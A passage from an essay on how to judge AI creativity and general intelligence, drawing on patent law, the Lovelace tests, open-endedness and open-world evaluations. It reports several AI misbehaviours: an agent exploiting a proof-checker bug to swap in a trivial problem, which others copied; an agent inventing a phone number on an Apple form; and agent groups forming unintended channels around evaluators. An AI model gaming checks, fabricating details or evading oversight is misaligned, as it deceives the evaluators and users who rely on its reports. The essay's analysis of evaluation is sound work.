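- The system that passed would know nothing after 1911. The one people want to use would have trained on far more text, and might be better at finding new ideas or more inclined to repeat accepted ones.

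The prediction would be much safer if a system passed the test on several unrelated discoveries. Benrimoh and colleagues think that passing on one would be remarkable, and on five or ten extraordinary. But few discoveries are suitable, and developers can guess most of them. They could prepare a system for relativity, calculus and quantum mechanics before the committee announced its choice, and Goodhart's law would apply here as it did to ARC.

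Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail and still become superintelligent, because it might do better with today's much larger body of knowledge. This is partly why they include the second phase, which would test historical creativity directly. However, the committee would have to judge the answers in that phase without an answer key.

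## Fixing how judgement is made instead of what the answer is

In the second phase of the Einstein test, a committee would have to judge new ideas without an answer key. Patent examiners already do this. Nobody can list next year's inventions in advance, so the law sets the question examiners ask about each one. A test of AI could work the same way. Its designer would decide beforehand who the judges are, what evidence they see and what question they answer, but not what a good answer looks like, and perhaps not even what the tasks are.

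### How patent law judges inventions nobody foresaw

American officials first tried to write rules for deciding which inventions deserved a patent. The Patent Act of 1790 gave that decision to three members of the government, including Thomas Jefferson, and the Supreme Court recounts in *Graham v. John Deere* (1966) that they drew up several rules. But Jefferson saw how slowly a general system was developing, and the work passed to the courts.

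In 1851 the US Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal, because the change took no more skill than an ordinary mechanic had. Judges then asked whether each device showed "invention", although the Court admitted in 1891 that nobody could define the word in a way that helped to decide cases. In 1952 Congress replaced that test with a rule that an invention cannot be patented if, as a whole, it would have been obvious at the time to a person with ordinary skill in the field.

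The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) tell US patent examiners to assume that this imaginary person knows the relevant earlier work. To decide how skilled the person is, examiners can consider how educated people in the field are, what problems they usually meet and how fast the field changes. The person also has "ordinary creativity" and can fit several earlier patents together like pieces of a puzzle.

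*Graham v. John Deere* sets out the steps. The examiner or judge finds out

1. what the earlier work, which lawyers call the prior art, contained;
2. how the new invention differs from it;
3. how much skill people in the field ordinarily have.

She then decides whether the differences would have been obvious to someone with that skill. The case concerned ploughs whose shanks, the bars that hold the blades, kept breaking in rocky soil. Graham had already patented a spring clamp that let the shank give way when it hit a stone. In a second patent he moved the shank from above a hinged plate to below it, and he later argued that this let the shank bend along its whole length. The Court held that anyone with ordinary skill who wanted more bending would have seen at once that the two parts should be swapped, so the second patent was invalid.

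The judges had to decide what an imaginary mechanic would have seen, although they needed neither a list of good ploughs nor a definition of creativity. The law therefore gives no reason to reject the rule claim.

The same question also still works as technology changes. The Court said in 1966 that its standard had stayed the same while technology advanced, and that inventors must be aware of the advances. The bar therefore rises without anyone writing a new test. ARC Prize, by contrast, has had to design new puzzles each time AI systems mastered the old ones.

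Patent law also ignores how the inventor got the idea. In 1941 the Court used the phrase "flash of creative genius", and in 1952 Congress added a sentence to the patent statute to make clear that inventors did not need one. Years of trial and error count just as much. Block and Deutsch would find this unsatisfactory in a test of intelligence, because both care about the process behind an answer.

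A patent is also weak evidence of value. The law requires an invention to be useful but not important, and many patented devices never sell. An examiner who applied the patent standard to AI would have a reasonable way to judge whether an idea was surprising, one of Boden's three conditions, but would need another way to judge its value.

### Two kinds of hindsight

An examiner reads the inventor's solution before she decides whether it was obvious, and most solutions look easier once somebody has explained them. Knowledge Ecology International's *A person of ordinary skill not an automaton* quotes the court's warning to judges in *Graham v. John Deere* not to read the new invention's lessons back into earlier work. Time made the value of Mendel's work easier to see, but it can also hide how difficult an idea was.

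The Court allows some later evidence as a partial remedy. Judges may consider whether the invention sold well, whether people had long felt a need for it and whether others had tried and failed to meet that need. If competent engineers searched for years without finding a solution, it probably wasn't obvious. Such evidence may emerge only after the invention, but it concerns how hard the problem was beforehand, so it fits the weak reading of the hindsight claim. Good sales are less convincing, since a product may sell because of its price or advertising.

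The Court showed the limits of this evidence in a second dispute decided in the same judgment. Cook Chemical owned a patent on a plastic sprayer for insecticide bottles, with a cap that held the pump down and stopped leaks during shipping. The industry had wanted such a sprayer for years, others had failed to make a good one, and Cook Chemical's sold well immediately. Two lower courts upheld the patent, largely for those reasons. The Supreme Court invalidated the patent because the sprayer differed only slightly from earlier devices. Another inventor's patent had made the solution apparent by 1953, so earlier failures no longer showed that the problem was difficult.

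A lower court later tried to control hindsight with a stricter rule. Judges could call a combination of old parts obvious only if they found some teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine those parts. In *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rigid use of that rule. The Court accepted that hindsight distorts judgement, but it would not let a rule against hindsight stop judges from using common sense. Lemley and Durie (2008), in *Obviousness of Inventions*, agree that rigid rules had led to several results that defied common sense, including the lower court's decision in this case.

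Jefferson's board and the lower court both tried to reduce the need for judgement by writing rules. Neither attempt lasted, which gives the rule claim some support.

### The Lovelace tests

Computer scientists have proposed standing questions of their own for creative machines. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had no pretensions to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). A machine passes if

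- it produces some output, such as a story;
- the output comes from a process the machine can repeat, not from a hardware fault;
- its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its structure, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a program called BRUTUS that wrote short stories about betrayal. It fails this test because they knew how it assembled each story.

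The main objection is that the test measures the designer's understanding rather than the machine's creativity. If designers can take as long as they like, perhaps no machine can pass, since people who could build a machine should eventually be able to explain its output. But if explaining an output means saying why a network with billions of parameters produced one word rather than another, a language model might pass with a dull sentence. The verdict could also change while the machine stayed the same, because a story that had passed would fail if researchers found a better way to trace the model's calculations.

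Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, proposed a replacement in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014). A human judge chooses a kind of work, such as a story or a picture, and adds constraints in ordinary language. For example, she might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl who loves him saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee checks that the request is not unrealistic for an average person. The machine passes the round if the judge is satisfied that the result is the kind of work she chose and meets her constraints.

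The judge then adds a constraint to make the next request harder, and continues until the machine fails. The machine's score is the round in which it first failed, averaged over all the judges. If it fails in rounds 8, 12 and 10 with three different judges, it scores 10. Everything in the procedure is fixed except the requests, and developers can't prepare stories for requests they can't predict. Shieber saw the same advantage in the unpredictable questions of a Turing test.

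Riedl's test is much easier to run than the original, but a machine can follow instructions without being very creative. His conditions don't require the story to be good, so a competent but forgettable story about a talking cat would pass. Current language models can probably satisfy long lists of such constraints. The scores also depend on the judges, since one person's ten constraints may be easier to combine than another's four. The referee removes only requests that are too hard for ordinary people.

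### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness by the judgement of an observer. A system is open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to her. "Novel" means that if she stops studying at any point, the system will later produce things she finds harder and harder to predict. "Learnable" means that she predicts the system's later products better if she has studied more of the earlier ones.

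Let ℓ(t, T) be her expected error when she has studied the first t products and tries to predict product number T. The two conditions are

- novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T);
- learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose that a system designs aircraft and an engineering student studies the designs in order. Her errors might look like this:

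| | Error on design 20 | Error on design 40 | Error on design 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After studying 10 designs | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| After studying 15 designs | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The errors increase along each row, so the designs keep surprising her, and decrease down each column, so she is learning. A machine that printed random static would fail, because studying old static does not help anyone predict new static.

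Hughes and colleagues point out that other observers would reach different verdicts about the same aircraft. The aircraft would not be learnable for a mouse, because it would never get better at predicting them. An alien who had already seen every possible aircraft would not find them novel. An examiner who uses this definition therefore has to name the observer as part of the test, much as Legg and Hutter's formula needs a reference machine.

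Making the definition depend on an observer avoids an argument about what is new in an absolute sense, but it causes a problem for very capable systems. If no human judge could learn anything from a system's theories, the system would not be open-ended to human judges, even if the theories were correct. The definition also has no separate condition for value. The observer's interests enter through her choice of what to predict and which errors matter, so an endless series of trivial but learnable puzzles might qualify. And because the novelty condition covers all future products, a finite trial can show only whether the pattern holds during the trial, not whether the system meets the condition.

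### Giving a system a real job

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a less formal approach, in which an AI agent does a long, messy task, usually in the real world, and people study how it went. The typical task would take a person days or weeks. Testers run only a few such tasks, read the agent's logs closely instead of relying on one score, and may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to test. No single feature is essential.

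One argument for this approach is that developers can train a system on any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark. Benchmarks can also understate a system's ability. A capable agent may fail because it encounters a CAPTCHA, and testers can't step in by hand on hundreds of tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run such tests regularly. In the first, an agent based on the model Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the paperwork than the programming. The paperwork included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's review forms. They rehearsed twice, stopping before the submission, and told the agent it was being evaluated.

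The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Kapoor and colleagues blame four of these on Apple's rules or a software crash and one on the agent, which had lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to building and submitting the app and the rest to checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to save money, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

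The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for one of Apple's forms instead of asking for one. Nobody had listed this as something to check, and a score that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed it. Apple's judgement was not very demanding, since Apple approved an app with a sound switch that does nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors.

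The main criterion in this test, whether Apple published the app, was fixed and simple. The open-ended part was how the researchers studied the agent's behaviour. The test also required little creativity, and it is better evidence about whether agents can handle unfamiliar bureaucracy than about whether they can have important ideas.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that one run is weak evidence of how reliable an agent is. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single attempt, so by the usual 95% standard, one success is compatible with any success rate from 5% to 100%. They also say that such tests can't rank models cleanly, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Repeating a test a year later is difficult too, since by then an agent may find accounts of the first attempt online.

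Human help makes the results harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that blaming the crash on the software and not the agent was a judgement call. They also suspect that their instructions contributed to the invented phone number, because they had told the agent they would count avoidable requests for help.

Some disagreements are easier to prevent because the two sides are judging different things. When Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had built a C compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, enthusiasts praised months of expert work done in days, while critics said that a competent engineer would have built a better one. Both could be right, since the enthusiasts were judging speed and the critics were judging quality. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state what ability they are measuring and what would follow from a success,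 record every intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. Testers can do all of this without knowing what the agent will do.

### Tests for systems that outperform people

Human judges may not be able to keep up with systems much more capable than they are. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could slow progress in AI. They say nobody yet knows how to design a finite, practical benchmark for general intelligence above the human level. They informally define a superintelligent system as one that regularly achieves what only large organisations of experts can. Comparing a system with such an organisation would take far too long and need too many people, but people who gave the system only mundane tasks would not recognise it as superintelligent.

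One route Genewein and colleagues suggest is to automate test-making. Systems could compete with one another, as chess programs do, so that the test gets harder as the opponents improve and no human has to know the best move. Or one system could set problems for others that separate strong solvers from weak ones. They also mention testing how well a system can compress many kinds of data, which is close to the theory behind Legg and Hutter's measure.

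In each case a designer could fix the method of producing tasks and leave the tasks open. This goes further than Chollet's rule, which relies on people to think of the next puzzle. But an automatic task generator may cover only a few kinds of difficulty, and a system that succeeds at every task it produces may still be bad at other kinds. Genewein and colleagues regard generality as the unsolved part of this approach.

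The other route is to give systems an open-ended goal that seems to require general intelligence and toward which people can measure progress, such as advancing science. This avoids having to choose the tasks, but results may arrive rarely and late. It is also still difficult to decide which results count as progress, and botanists took thirty-four years to recognize that Mendel's did.

Capable systems may also manipulate the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents then complained to the others, tried to alert the organisers and eventually started a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think that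 the agents who objected could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish it or call in the experimenters. This gives some hope that AI systems could serve as referees, although they would have to resist persuasion and avoid siding with the cheats.

### When money depends on the verdict

Microsoft and OpenAI once had to agree beforehand how they would decide whether OpenAI had built an AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights would end when it did. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition may be adequate as a statement of purpose, but it doesn't specify how to count the work or measure the performance.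 A reported profit threshold of $100 billion was much easier to check, but had little to do with intelligence.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The announcement did not name the experts, explain how the companies would choose them or give the standard they would apply. In February 2026, the two companies said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

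Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments will now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive rights only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
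| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes from the wording about payments that the AGI clause has been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal. The full contract is not public, so the panel could still have some role, but the main payments and licences seem to have depended on it for only about six months.

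With a great deal of money at stake, the two companies, both well advised, chose to replace a disputed judgement with dates and a cap, which leave much less to argue about. A date is a clear criterion, though it doesn't measure anything about the technology. The change doesn't prove that a panel could not have recognised AGI, since the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

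### Thresholds for named abilities

AI developers also need to decide in advance when a model requires stronger safeguards, and their safety frameworks do this without defining general intelligence. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also published frameworks that name particular dangerous abilities.

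Testers can apply such a threshold without knowing the flaws beforehand, because they can see whether an attack works. Developers can also act without settling whether the model is intelligent or creative. A narrow system could cross the threshold, and a system that some people call an AGI might not. Somebody still has to judge which systems are "well-defended" and how many are "many", but these are easier questions than whether a model can think.

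Thresholds cover only the dangers somebody thought to list. OpenAI's 2025 framework stopped tracking persuasion. It also named several areas for further research without setting thresholds for them, including working independently for long periods and deliberately hiding abilities during tests. These choices may have been sensible, but they were guesses about which abilities would matter.

Genewein and colleagues describe recent incidents in which groups of agents had a goal, an automatic evaluator and a lot of computing power. When standard approaches failed, the agents began to coordinate and look for other ways to reach the goal, which can create unintended communication channels. A threshold for hacking ability would not cover this tendency to self-organise. Genewein and colleagues point out that people build automatic evaluations mainly for behaviour they expect, so the evaluations may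 detect almost nothing else.

A framework could partly make up for this by adding a procedure to its list. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a second agent watch the first while it works and report anything unusual. A developer could also commit in advance to pausing a test and calling in outside reviewers whenever a system did something important that no threshold covered. This would make someone responsible for noticing such cases, although the reviewers would still have to decide what counts as important.

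### What judgement costs

Judges may reach different verdicts even when they are supposed to apply the same standard. One federal appeals court upheld Graham's plough patent in 1955, and another held it invalid in 1964. The Supreme Court agreed with the second result but said neither court had used the correct test. It also complained of a "notorious difference" between the standards of the Patent Office and the courts. Expert panels often agree closely about modest work such as children's collages, but an AI test would need them most for work that is much harder to judge.

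Careful judgement is also slow. The Patent Office received almost 100,000 applications a year in the mid-1960s and had a backlog of more than 200,000. AI systems could make such backlogs far worse, because they can produce ideas much faster than experts can read them. OpenAI released over 700 mathematical manuscripts at once, and that was in a field where software can do part of the checking.

Using AI models as judges would make the work cheaper, but it might not add much evidence. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artifact Creation*, warn that a model judge may share the preferences or blind spots of the model that did the work. Suppose that three judges each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only

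3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time, and adding a hundred more copies of the same judge will not help. A panel of models from different companies might do better, but only to the extent that their mistakes really differ.

Judges can also come under pressure from people who care about the result. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would have gained from a finding of AGI and Microsoft would have lost, so each had a reason to care who sat on the panel. Even Metaculus's question about weak AGI, despite its exact numbers, may be decided by the votes of three people. In AI testing, the company that built a system often reports how well it did. Kapoor and colleagues found that accounts of open-world evaluations often come only from the people who ran them, with little independent checking.

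Patent law handles such pressure mainly by separating roles. The inventor applies, a government examiner decides, and either a disappointed inventor or a rival can go to court. The examiner must also record the facts she relied on and explain why they make the invention obvious or not, so that a later judge can find any mistakes. An AI panel could work under similar rules, with members chosen before the test, published reasons and logs, and a right of appeal to people who had no part in the first decision. This would add expense, and the panel might still reach the wrong answer, as patent courts sometimes do.
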